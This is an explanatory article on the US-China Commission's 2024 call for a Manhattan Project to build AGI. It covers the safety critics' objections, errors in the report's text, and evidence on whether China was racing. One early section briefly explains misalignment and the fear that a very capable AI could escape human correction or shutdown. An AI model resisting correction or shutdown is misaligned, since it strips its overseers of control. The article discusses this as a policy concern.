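# AI safety critics of the US-China Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

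## What the Commission proposed and who objected

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" so that the United States would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. Several people who work on or write about the safety of advanced AI objected within days, and others followed over the next four months. They disputed the evidence that China was racing and argued that a race to AGI could go badly even for the country that won it.

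Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security, and to report each year with recommendations. Its twelve members hold hearings, travel, receive classified briefings and pay for outside research. They cannot pass laws, fund the programs they recommend or give orders to federal agencies, so their recommendations have no effect unless Congress or the president acts on them. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story from the day the report was published, Tong described the Commission as known for hawkish proposals.

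The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, 2024, listed the AGI program first among its 32 recommendations. The commissioners marked ten recommendations as the most important, and all twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. Their vote covered the whole report, from Taiwan to unsafe consumer goods, so it is weak evidence of how much each commissioner cared about AGI.

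### The program, the contracts and the DX rating

The Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It named no lead agency, budget or deadline for the program. The recommendation also includes two specific measures.

One of the Commission's proposals was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority," with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to promise a company anything beyond the current budget. With multiyear authority, a firm deciding whether to build a data center would have a committed government customer for much of the time the center takes to pay for itself.

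The other measure is a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can attach a priority rating to an order, and the supplier must then fill that order ahead of its unrated ones. DX is the highest rating. For example, a manufacturer of cooling equipment that could not meet the delivery dates for both a hospital's unrated order and a DX-rated order for an AI data center would have to delay the hospital's, even if the hospital ordered first. The rating changes who gets chips and cooling units first but does not by itself increase the supply. The Commission did not define the "ecosystem", so it is unclear how many industries would have to reschedule their orders.

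Neither measure sets up a government laboratory. Taken literally, the details describe a large purchasing program, and most of the drama comes from the comparison to the Manhattan Project.

The original Manhattan Project was the US-led effort that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It cost about $2 billion. The Army directed it from 1942 and hired companies and universities to do much of the work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already applied the comparison to AI in his June 2024 essay series, "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, argued that private startups could neither protect it from Chinese spies nor manage it safely, and expected the government to draw the leading labs into a national project. This would give the state a more direct role than the Commission's contracts imply.

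### The ideas behind the dispute

The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Critics found these two standards hard to reconcile. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually refers to more advanced AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of the critics expect ASI to follow soon after AGI, because a system that can do any mental work can also do AI research and so could help build its own successor.

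Their worry about such systems starts with how developers make them. Developers train a modern AI model on data and feedback rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they have only limited means of checking what goals the training has produced. Alignment is the problem of making those goals match what the developers intend. If a very capable system is misaligned, critics fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct it, restrain it or shut it down.

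A race to AGI makes both problems harder. Two countries close to AGI might each want another year of testing. But if each expects the other to skip the tests, each has a reason to skip its own, and both end up taking a risk that neither wanted. Even a mistaken belief that a rival is rushing can create this pressure.

### The commissioners' case

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, appears to have been the idea's sponsor. In a February 2025 interview with Axios, he recalled telling his colleagues, when he "put this idea on the table", that everyone was headed toward AGI and the only question was who would arrive first. He called it critical that the United States be "the first mover". Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, cited history. He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit a period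 of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was already racing.

Kuiken argued, independently of that last claim, that the United States should expect to be surprised at any time by how advanced China is, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China has pulled ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model close to the best American ones, and Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, found the timing helpful. In May 2025, The Washington Times (2025) quoted Kuiken on China's AI developers: "I assume that their best is behind the curtain."

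This is a somewhat sensible rule for planning against a secretive rival, but no observation of China could count against it. A visible Chinese AGI program would justify a race, and the absence of one would only suggest better concealment. The argument then depends on the claim that being first is worth a great deal, which the commissioners mostly took as given.

Kuiken told Axios that the method "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", with the details left to the executive branch. He said that the space race, the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had all been contracts with industry. This is only partly true of the Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford under contract, but the Army directed the project and the government owned the plants and the bombs. When Axios asked about humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would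 rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. But the recommendation has no provision on who would own an AGI built with public money or who would decide how to use it.

Helberg gave an even more modest example of a public-private partnership, suggesting that faster permits for data centers might help because energy was a bottleneck in training large models. So the commissioners' own descriptions ranged from something like the atomic bomb project to permitting reform, and a critic could reasonably be unsure which to argue against.

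### The critics

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing a book about the race to superintelligence, was the first of these critics. He published *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* in his newsletter, Obsolete, on the day the report came out, and also posted it on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place. He had searched the report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found none. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist well known on the forum, added a long comment asking what the United States would do after winning the race.

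Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, responded on November 20. The institute is a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race "a suicide race", arguing that nobody knows how to control AGI. He proposed "Tool AI" as the alternative, by which he means powerful AI built for particular uses and kept under human control.

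Two newsletters covered the subject that same week. One was Zvi Mowshowitz's long roundup of AI news, which people in the safety community read closely. The other was Transformer, a weekly AI policy briefing edited by the journalist Shakeel Hashim. Hashim's item relied on Lovely's and Dean Ball's readings of the report, so it is not fully independent evidence.

Ball is a policy writer from outside the safety community who has often argued against regulating AI early. Transformer quoted him as complaining that the Commission gave no justification for its most radical recommendation. That objection doesn't depend on any view about whether AI could escape human control, so the critics can cite Ball on this point, though he does not support their views on control.

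Longer critiques came later. "The Manhattan Trap", published in December 2024 by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, two researchers at AI safety organizations, argues that a race to ASI defeats its own purpose. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Fortune (2025) quoted their warning that a push for a superweapon "risks prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions". Schmidt and Wang rejected a Manhattan Project for AGI even though they wanted the United States to compete hard with China in AI.

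### What became of the recommendation

The phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" tends to blur the difference between a state AGI program and general support for AI. In a state AGI program, the government adopts AGI as its own goal and pays to reach it. General support is much broader and includes research grants, export controls, easier permits, and contracts for existing products. By December 2026, there was plenty of general support, but no state AGI program had come to light in the US.

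In February 2025, according to Axios, the commissioners were still circulating their report among lawmakers, while Congress was busy with its budget. No bill to create the program appears to have followed. Personal Learnings' *Why Washington Fixates on AI*, a repost of a Foreign Policy newsletter, describes a speech in which Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, also called for a Manhattan Project-like effort, but for AI in general rather than AGI specifically.

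Proposals in 2026 differed from the Commission's. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), introduced by Senators Husted and Warner, would require an official report on China's strength in AI, which is roughly the assessment critics had found missing from the Commission's own work. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite approach to the Commission and proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) urged the country to build an American alternative to China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because it was concerned about market share and dependence on Chinese technology.

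The defense secretary can assign a DX rating without a new law. It is unclear whether any AI item has received one.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, is the closest thing in name to the Commission's program. It is led by the Department of Energy, whose laboratories descend in part from the wartime project. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, put federal agencies' commitments at over $5 billion across 278 projects. The mission belongs with general support because its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI.

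The administration's vocabulary has since moved past AGI. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This relabels the whole field and has little to do with ASI as researchers use the term. The White House announced an accord with AI companies the same day, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president preferred working with the companies to regulating them. A few days later, Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, described a new group under the director of national intelligence whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. This membership suggests that the group is more a coordinating body than a laboratory.

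By September 2026, the argument in Washington had partly reversed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that debate over whether to slow down the most advanced AI dominated the month. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to slow development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, so the companies' restraint remained voluntary.

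The Commission's emphasis also shifted. The introduction to its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) lists AI alongside quantum computing as a technology that could strengthen China's military and intelligence services. The big new initiative that year was for quantum, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quoted a passage that put AI in parentheses, "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)". In March 2026, a paper by one of the Commission's analysts returned to AGI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) repeated the 2024 definition and contrasted it with China's "general AI", a term for broadly capable systems that the Chinese government wants to adapt to particular industries.

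By August 2026 Kuiken, now vice chair, had a different priority. He told Reuters, in comments on a Commission report about Chinese data policy, that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation", as relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has one chapter on data and one on China's bid to control the chips, models and other layers of AI technology. Radio Free Asia's summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), lists no AGI program among the report's AI proposals, which include security reviews for sensitive uses of Chinese open-weight models and a requirement that exporters of advanced chips to China show they are not reducing American supply.

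## What critics found in the report's text

Several of the first objections concerned the report's wording, so readers can check them against the text. Most are correct, but a few are overstated and one of the critics' figures is wrong. The report discusses AI mainly in Chapter 3, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which has 67 pages before its endnotes. About 26 of those pages cover AI, and the rest cover Chinese innovation policy, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The AGI recommendation appears at the front of the chapter and again in the full list of recommendations near the end of the report.

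### Two standards in one definition

The Commission's definition of AGI requires a system both to match people in every cognitive domain and to beat the best of them at every task. Lovely objected in Obsolete that these are different goals, so it is unclear what achieving the program's aim would mean. He added that noticing this doesn't require technical expertise.

Suppose a team of AI systems and a team of professional forecasters answer the same questions about coming events, and their scores are too close to show which team is better. The AI systems meet the first standard in this one domain because they are as good as the professionals, but they fail the second because they have not surpassed them. The chapter does contain a clear case of an AI meeting the second standard at a single task. In May 2017, Google's AlphaGo beat the top Chinese player at the board game Go. The Commission's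 definition requires that kind of win at every task.

Once the program was funded, officials who used the first standard could declare success and wind it down, while those who used the second would want to keep paying the contractors. It would also be hard to say who had won the race. China's best system might match skilled people in every field, while the best American one beat the top experts in most fields but lagged in a few. China would then have won by the first standard, but neither country would have won by the second.

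Read strictly, the Commission's wording does give the program a definite finish line, contrary to Lovely's complaint. The Commission joined the two standards with "and", so a system has to meet both. Any system that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task is already at least as good as people in every domain, so the first standard is redundant and the second is the finish line. But the second standard is closer to what researchers call ASI than to AGI. A member of Congress who took "AGI" in its usual sense would be voting for a more ambitious project than the name suggests and, if the critics are right about control, a more dangerous one.

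The Commission wrote that AGI is "generally defined" this way but did not say by whom. One of its analysts repeated the definition unchanged in March 2026, 16 months after Lovely's objection, so the Commission seems content with the wording.

### The missing case for AGI

A more serious complaint is that the Commission gave no reasons for its top recommendation. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report, all in the recommendation to race to it. Ball reported that, as far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear nowhere outside that recommendation in about 800 pages.

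Chapter 3 supports the critics' findings. Its main text uses the term AGI only in the recommendation on page 171. In the closing section on implications for the United States, the passage on AI covers chips, open models and Chinese access to cloud computing, but not AGI or a national program. The nearest thing to a Manhattan Project in the body of the chapter is Project 596, which produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. The Commission also drew on its February 2024 hearing about emerging technologies, but the testimony it cites in the chapter concerns state funding, online influence operations, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, not AGI.

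The Commission did argue for leading in AI in general. It wrote that leadership in AI could reshape the global balance of power, and cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. It also described Chinese work on AI for drones, surveillance and battlefield decisions. A commissioner could reply to Ball that AGI is the most powerful form of AI, so the reasons for leading in AI also apply to AGI.

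This reply is a fair defense of the goal, but it does not explain why a crash program is needed. The Commission itself found that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and private companies had built most of that lead. The chapter's evidence on state-directed technology is also mixed. The Commission quoted researchers who found that most Chinese "guidance funds", which combine state and private money to invest in favored industries, "fail to live up to their ambitions". It did not discuss whether this was a warning about large government programs in general or whether Congress would manage one better.

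Some of the chapter's other recommendations have much more analysis behind them than the AGI proposal does. The Commission's call to require government approval of Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies rests on about ten pages of analysis, with detailed accounts of the Chinese firms BGI and WuXi. But the Commission also wanted to bar China-based investors from board seats at American companies in strategic technologies, and the body of the chapter contains almost nothing about that either.

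Ball, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length in *AI #91*, suspected that some of the report's authors had inserted the proposal to make the idea respectable and see how the public reacted. Transformer was harsher and called the idea more like "a throwaway line" meant to grab attention. Ball's main evidence was that the terms did not appear elsewhere, which the chapter confirms. Kuiken's recollection of putting the idea to his colleagues also fits the idea having come from the commissioners rather than the staff's research, though it is not evidence of their motive.

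Ball's other evidence, the report's prose, was weaker. He singled out the phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds" as unlike the rest of the report, but the chapter has "surpass", a much more ordinary word, instead of "usurp". The text that Mowshowitz quoted also has "usurp". More importantly, it gives the DX rating to the "AGI ecosystem", while the chapter gives it to the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", which would cover many more suppliers. It is unclear where the variant text came from.

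Mowshowitz complained that the Commission had made a race its top priority without understanding what that would mean "or justifying that anywhere". He also objected to its "zero mention of any downside risks". But he told readers not to read too much into the proposal. He wrote that the commissioners were not senior people and that a real Manhattan Project would depend on secrecy.

Neither writer treated the missing argument as proof that the program was a bad idea. Ball said he held his opposition to an AGI Manhattan Project lightly. Mowshowitz thought nobody had yet made a convincing case for one, in the report or elsewhere, and that starting now would be "at least premature".

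### Searches for safety and alignment

Two LessWrong readers searched different documents for any sign that the Commission had thought about the safety of AGI. One searched the full report for "alignment" and found no use of the word in its AI sense. This reader was commenting on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a post that linked to the Reuters story.

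The other reader searched the list of recommendations and found nothing on AI safety, AI alignment or AI evaluation. Similar words did appear in recommendations on other subjects, such as an investigation of safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices from China, and a report evaluating Hong Kong's role in getting around export controls.

A search for "alignment" in the main text of Chapter 3 finds a passage on keeping Chinese research in "alignment with Party priorities" and a mention of a "realignment" of China's data centers. The Commission never discusses how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Its AGI recommendation, as it appears in the chapter, sets no testing or safety conditions on the money or the DX rating.

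The chapter does contain some material on AI risk. A text box on pages 199 and 200 covers China's part in international talks on AI safety, including a UK summit in November 2023 and a closed meeting with American officials in Geneva in May 2024. The Commission focused mainly on whether China would accept limits on military AI, and concluded that China had shown little willingness to. It also noted that the United States had invited China and Russia to commit to keeping nuclear weapons under human rather than AI control. That invitation is about as close as the chapter comes to discussing loss of control of AI.

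A few pages later, the Commission reported fears among experts in both countries that AI could speed up a crisis by encouraging hasty decisions. It added that poor data and limited insight into how algorithms work could mislead commanders. These safety problems overlap with the critics' concerns about systems that nobody fully understands, but the Commission presented them mostly as reasons why Chinese leaders might hesitate to rely on AI. It did not ask whether an American program racing to AGI would face the same problems.

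The Commission proposed no tests for an American AGI. The most detailed testing rules in the chapter are China's, which require companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check that a model gives "safe" answers, and to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse. Roughly half of the questions to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, so the Commission had good reason to treat the rules as censorship that could hold back Chinese models.

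Mowshowitz's "zero mention" is therefore accurate for the recommendation, which he was describing, but would be too strong for the whole chapter. The Commission could respond that its job is to study China, not the technical problems of AI. That explains the gap in the chapter better than the gap in the recommendation, which is about what the United States should build.

### The mistakes and whether they matter

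Lovely also found errors that made him doubt the authors' grasp of AI. On page 180, the Commission refers to OpenAI's "generative model ChatGPT-3", which does not exist. ChatGPT is a chatbot that launched in 2022 on a model called GPT-3.5. Lovely wrote that the name "ChatGPT-3" appears multiple times in the report. It appears once in the main text of Chapter 3.

He also objected that the Commission confused ChatGPT with its underlying models when comparing performance. A footnote on the Chinese company Baidu does list "ChatGPT and GPT-4" as if they were two models, but there the Commission was repeating Baidu's own comparison.

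The other two errors are easy to confirm. On page 196 the Commission wrote that "OpenAI, a closed model, cut off China's access to its services", but OpenAI is a company, not a model. The mistake doesn't affect the surrounding argument that a company can withdraw a closed model from Chinese users but cannot take back an open one. On page 194 the Commission wrote that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". This makes no sense, because the models produce these outputs rather than transmit algorithms into them.

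Lovely thought the second sentence was a garbled paraphrase of a McKinsey definition. He was probably right, because a footnote on page 203 cites McKinsey for a sound definition of generative AI as algorithms that can create new content.

The critics missed a few errors. On page 189, the Commission listed 33, 28 and 22 overseas data center zones for three Chinese companies but gave the total as 81 instead of 83. On page 201, a sentence seems to be missing, so a passage on how AI could help Chinese commanders leads directly into a list of reasons for them to be wary of it. These errors look like hurried editing, which is much less serious than the scientific fraud Tegmark alleged.

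Lovely also made a mistake, giving the report's length as "793 pages with 344 endnotes" when Chapter 3 alone has 626. The correct figure would, if anything, have strengthened his argument, because it shows how heavily the Commission documented other subjects.

A LessWrong commenter whom Lovely addressed as Seth welcomed the article as important pushback but thought the list of errors was somewhere between irrelevant and harmful. Seth argued that people can see AGI would be a very big deal even if they understand very little of the detail, and that the many experts who expect it soon could be right. Seth thought criticizing the authors' expertise would only start a fight when everyone needed a sensible discussion.

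Lovely answered that these were basic factual errors and incoherent statements more than technical ones, and that such sloppiness should affect how seriously people took the report. He thought a congressional commission calling for a militaristic AI arms race should at least have had the draft read by someone who knew that ChatGPT-3 doesn't exist. Mowshowitz wrote that the errors "don't inherently matter", but that people who knew the subject well would not have made them.

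Seth is right that the recommendation doesn't depend on any of these errors. But Lovely has the better argument about trust. When a report explains its reasoning, readers can judge that and overlook the typos. The Commission gave almost no reasoning for its AGI recommendation, so a member of Congress has to rely largely on its reputation for careful work, and the errors weaken that reputation.

The close readers showed that the Commission supported its proposal poorly. The commissioners receive classified briefings and may have had reasons they could not print, although they could have told Congress that such reasons existed. A race might still be wise, despite the weak argument in Chapter 3, if China were close to AGI and getting there first would make the United States safer, but reading the report more closely cannot settle whether either condition holds.

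## Whether China was racing, and whether a US program would make it race

On the day the Commission published its report, Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely responded in Obsolete that the report contained no evidence for this, though he did not rule out that China was racing. He asked why, if Helberg had solid evidence, the Commission had left it out. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

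Whether China was racing depended partly on whether "China" meant its companies or its government. Some Chinese companies were trying to build AGI, and the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both hoped to build it. The government had said since 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But the Commission's program would respond to a Chinese state effort that had adopted AGI as its goal and was concentrating money and chips on it. Lovely and Helberg disagreed about whether such an effort existed.

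Lovely later told Seth, the LessWrong commenter, that the Commission's failure to find evidence that China was racing was fairly convincing evidence that it wasn't. That argument depends on the Commission having looked. It seems more likely that it didn't, because its technology chapter never discusses AGI outside the recommendation.

### China's official plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that aimed to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI still cites this goal, according to Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. Lovely read the surrounding passage as ordinary industrial policy. The State Council wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars by his conversion. The data company Statista was projecting a 2030 market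 of $155 billion in China, $224 billion in the United States and $827 billion worldwide. China could therefore hit its target and still have less than a quarter of the projected world market. Some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person in a single year, so a government expecting AGI would presumably have aimed higher.

The comparison is rough, because Statista and the State Council may not have counted the same products. Still, later figures support Lovely's reading. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that the plan's target for 2025 was only 400 billion. If Xi was counting the same industries, China reached its 2030 target about four years early, which it could have done by selling a lot of factory software and smart devices.

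Seth thought the 2017 plan was irrelevant to what Chinese leaders privately believed in 2024, because the State Council wrote it five years before ChatGPT and almost everyone had changed their minds about AI since. Seth argued that if Beijing had an internal policy of racing to AGI, it had probably adopted it recently. Lovely agreed that the plan was not the best guide. He had also cited a Communist Party document from July 2024, which Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. But Lovely warned readers to treat such statements with some skepticism, since leaders have reasons to exaggerate how cooperative they are.

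Plans like this one are better evidence than diplomatic speeches because local officials and companies act on them. These plans show where most of the effort is going, but they cannot rule out a small secret program or an unannounced change of policy.

### What visitors heard

"There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race," Gwern wrote in a comment on Lovely's article. The comment relied on Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who had just spent three weeks in China. According to Gwern, Hsu found no interest there in an AI arms race. He found a "quiet confidence", which Gwern equated with apathy, that the Chinese could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and make more money from it.

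Hsu's own recording is less reassuring. He said the people he met were confident that China would get its AI training done and was "not going to fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI". He described national plans to build data centers, supply them with power and make their chips in China. Gwern had also passed on Hsu's description of Chinese science as "mafia"-like and averse to daring research, but Hsu was talking mainly about careerism in academic physics, where he said the same habits were spreading in the West. He later clarified that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, AGI and ASI, although he thought few people in China, and nobody at the top of government, believed a singularity was imminent.

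So Hsu's account supports Gwern's claim that China had no crash program to reach AGI first, but not the claim that nobody in China was trying to keep up. It is weak evidence on both points, because Hsu's AI contacts in Beijing were venture capitalists and technologists, and he said he could not repeat much of what they told him. Gwern was somewhat tentative about the broader view. In an essay on Chinese AI, Gwern (2024) called it "far from obvious" that there was a real arms race, and admitted to knowing no Mandarin.

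Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, returned from a two-week trip with a similar impression. He found considerable technical competence, but little funding or political will for a push to AGI. The two travelers' agreement is some evidence, but neither could know what the Politburo had discussed in private.

### The missile gap and the fear of surprise

Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. Lovely thought OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had echoed the phrase a week earlier, when he warned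 in a speech of a "compute gap" with China.

The comparison is a good reason to ask for evidence before an expensive buildup, but it doesn't prove that Helberg was wrong. It also applies better to hardware than to intentions. American intelligence could count missiles and can look for large data centers, but it might see little sign that Chinese leaders had decided to aim for AGI until construction started.

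Kuiken's advice to expect surprises from China guards against the opposite mistake. China has kept strategic secrets before. Hsu mentioned that it concealed the identity of Yu Min, the physicist behind its hydrogen bomb, for about 30 years. But a Chinese program on the American scale would be much harder to hide than one physicist, because it would need enormous numbers of chips, many of them from suppliers that Washington watches closely. Kuiken's advice is more convincing as a reason to spend money on finding out what China is doing than as a reason to race without finding out.

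On November 20, 2024, one day after the Commission published its report, DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model, R1. Seth correctly took this as a sign that China was not far behind. The preview was much weaker evidence that the Chinese state was racing, because DeepSeek was a private company that had grown out of a hedge fund.

### What China has pursued since 2024

Beijing paid more attention to AI after DeepSeek released the full R1 in January 2025. That April the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi told members that China needed superiority in AI and better domestic chips and software, according to CSET's translation of the state media summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also called for using China's "new nationwide system" (the wording in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI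 in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*), which means concentrating the resources of the state, companies and universities on a chosen technology, much as China did for its nuclear weapons.

This is some of the best public evidence for Helberg's side, but in the same session Xi also asked for AI to be oriented toward applications. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+ Initiative", which set targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. In a staff paper, Luong, the Commission's own analyst, described widespread adoption as the organizing principle of Chinese AI policy. In Luong's account, Beijing expects to lead through constant use and improvement of AI across the economy, not "through a single breakthrough model". That is close to the opposite of what Helberg told Reuters, although a staff paper does not bind the commissioners.

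Luong also explained that the Chinese term 通用人工智能, often translated as "artificial general intelligence", means broadly capable AI in Chinese documents, whether or not it matches human intelligence. Some local governments in China have announced policies to promote it, so an English-speaking reader could find dozens of Chinese "AGI" policies that are about better software for hospitals and factories. Because the term covers both kinds of AI, its use alone doesn't settle whether China is pursuing human-level AI.

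Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, was blunter than Luong. He told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* both describe China as competing differently from the United States, partly because of the constraints China faces. These analysts draw on many of the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

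Sheehan argued on the podcast Your Undivided Attention that Beijing's behavior suggested it was not pursuing a Manhattan Project. A government that had 5 million leading chips and wanted such a project would probably not tell local officials all over the country to deploy AI in healthcare and manufacturing, because every chip running a hospital's software is unavailable for the project. Beijing has told its local officials to do this. Such a policy is harder to fake than a speech, although some of those uses need only cheap chips that would be of little help in training a frontier model.

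Even the House Homeland Security Committee, one of the bodies in Congress more suspicious of China, now describes a race for customers and influence rather than for AGI. In November 2026 it found that China was giving away open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on it. The committee's report has a classified annex, which may contain more.

Xi gave his most detailed speech on AI to date in Shanghai in July 2026. He spoke of upgrading traditional industries, keeping AI "always under human control" and refining measures to "forestall loss of control", but he did not mention AGI. Earlier that month he had warned Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China read this as a hardening of his tone in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). Sheehan cautioned that Chinese officials have used "controllable" to mean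 several things, including state control over the technology. Xi closed the speech with an old saying about adapting to changing circumstances, which Sheehan tentatively took to mean that the policy could change if the technology did.

China's approach might also change if it had more chips. Luong left open whether that approach was a "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". If Beijing prefers adoption to AGI, it would use extra chips to put more AI in factories, but if it has settled for adoption because it lacks chips, a better supply could produce the race that Helberg described. The public evidence does not clearly show which is true.

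### How large the gap is

China was far behind the United States in spending and computing power. Luong cited estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate for China was higher, at $98 billion, but under a third of the American figure. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

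In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the consultancy Rhodium Group projected that in 2027 the United States would have between 6 and 12 times the computing power available to Chinese firms, depending mostly on how strictly Washington controlled chips and the renting of American data centers. The range was wider for 2030, from 3 to 17 times, because by then much would also depend on how many chips China could make for itself.

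The gap between the models is much smaller. Luong reported that in early 2026 China's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on an index that combines many benchmarks. He also reported that the Chinese model cost about a quarter as much to use. Luong still put the best American models slightly ahead by most measures. These comparisons leave out unreleased American models, so the true gap is probably larger.

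A country with a tenth of another's computing power can still be only slightly behind in models if it follows closely. The House committee attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and Luong described how Chinese companies build on one another's open releases. This fits Hsu's account of a country determined to keep up. The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore a poor measure of China's intent, because a good follower stays close whether or not it plans to overtake. If an American program sped up progress at the frontier, such a follower would speed up too.

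### Would an American program start a race?

Several critics who said China was not racing in 2024 also predicted that a US program would make it race. Even if they were right about 2024, the prediction could be wrong, because Beijing might ignore the program or lack the chips to respond.

Todd had asked people in China what might make the Chinese government take AGI seriously. Most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that the fastest way would be a high-profile AI project led by the US government, especially one with the explicit goal of US dominance. This single suggestion is sometimes wrongly retold as the consensus of Todd's sources.

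The reasoning behind this claim is better than its sourcing. Chinese leaders can dismiss a startup founder who predicts AGI within a few years, because founders need to attract investment. They would find it harder to dismiss Congress spending many billions of dollars on the same prediction. The program would also reveal what the United States meant to do with AGI, since the Commission had proposed "racing to and acquiring" it in a report about competition with China. Beijing could then redirect chips from hospitals and factories to its best laboratories, using the nationwide system that Xi had already invoked. Todd concluded that a country wanting to keep its lead should stay quiet and hope the situation lasted. If the United States went ahead with the program anyway, he thought it would need much stricter export restrictions.

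Congress never funded the program, so the prediction that it would make China race hasn't been tested directly. No Chinese state program for AGI has come to light in response to milder provocations, including the Genesis Mission and Trump's order on "Super Intelligence". If anything made Beijing take AGI more seriously, it seems to have been DeepSeek's success at home. This is slight evidence against the strongest form of the prediction, that a dramatic American announcement would be enough to start a race. It is weaker evidence about how China would respond to a real crash program, which would involve far more money and a much clearer threat.

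After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Xi's call in July for human control of AI also conceded little, since Chinese policy documents had used the phrase since 2021, according to Sheehan.

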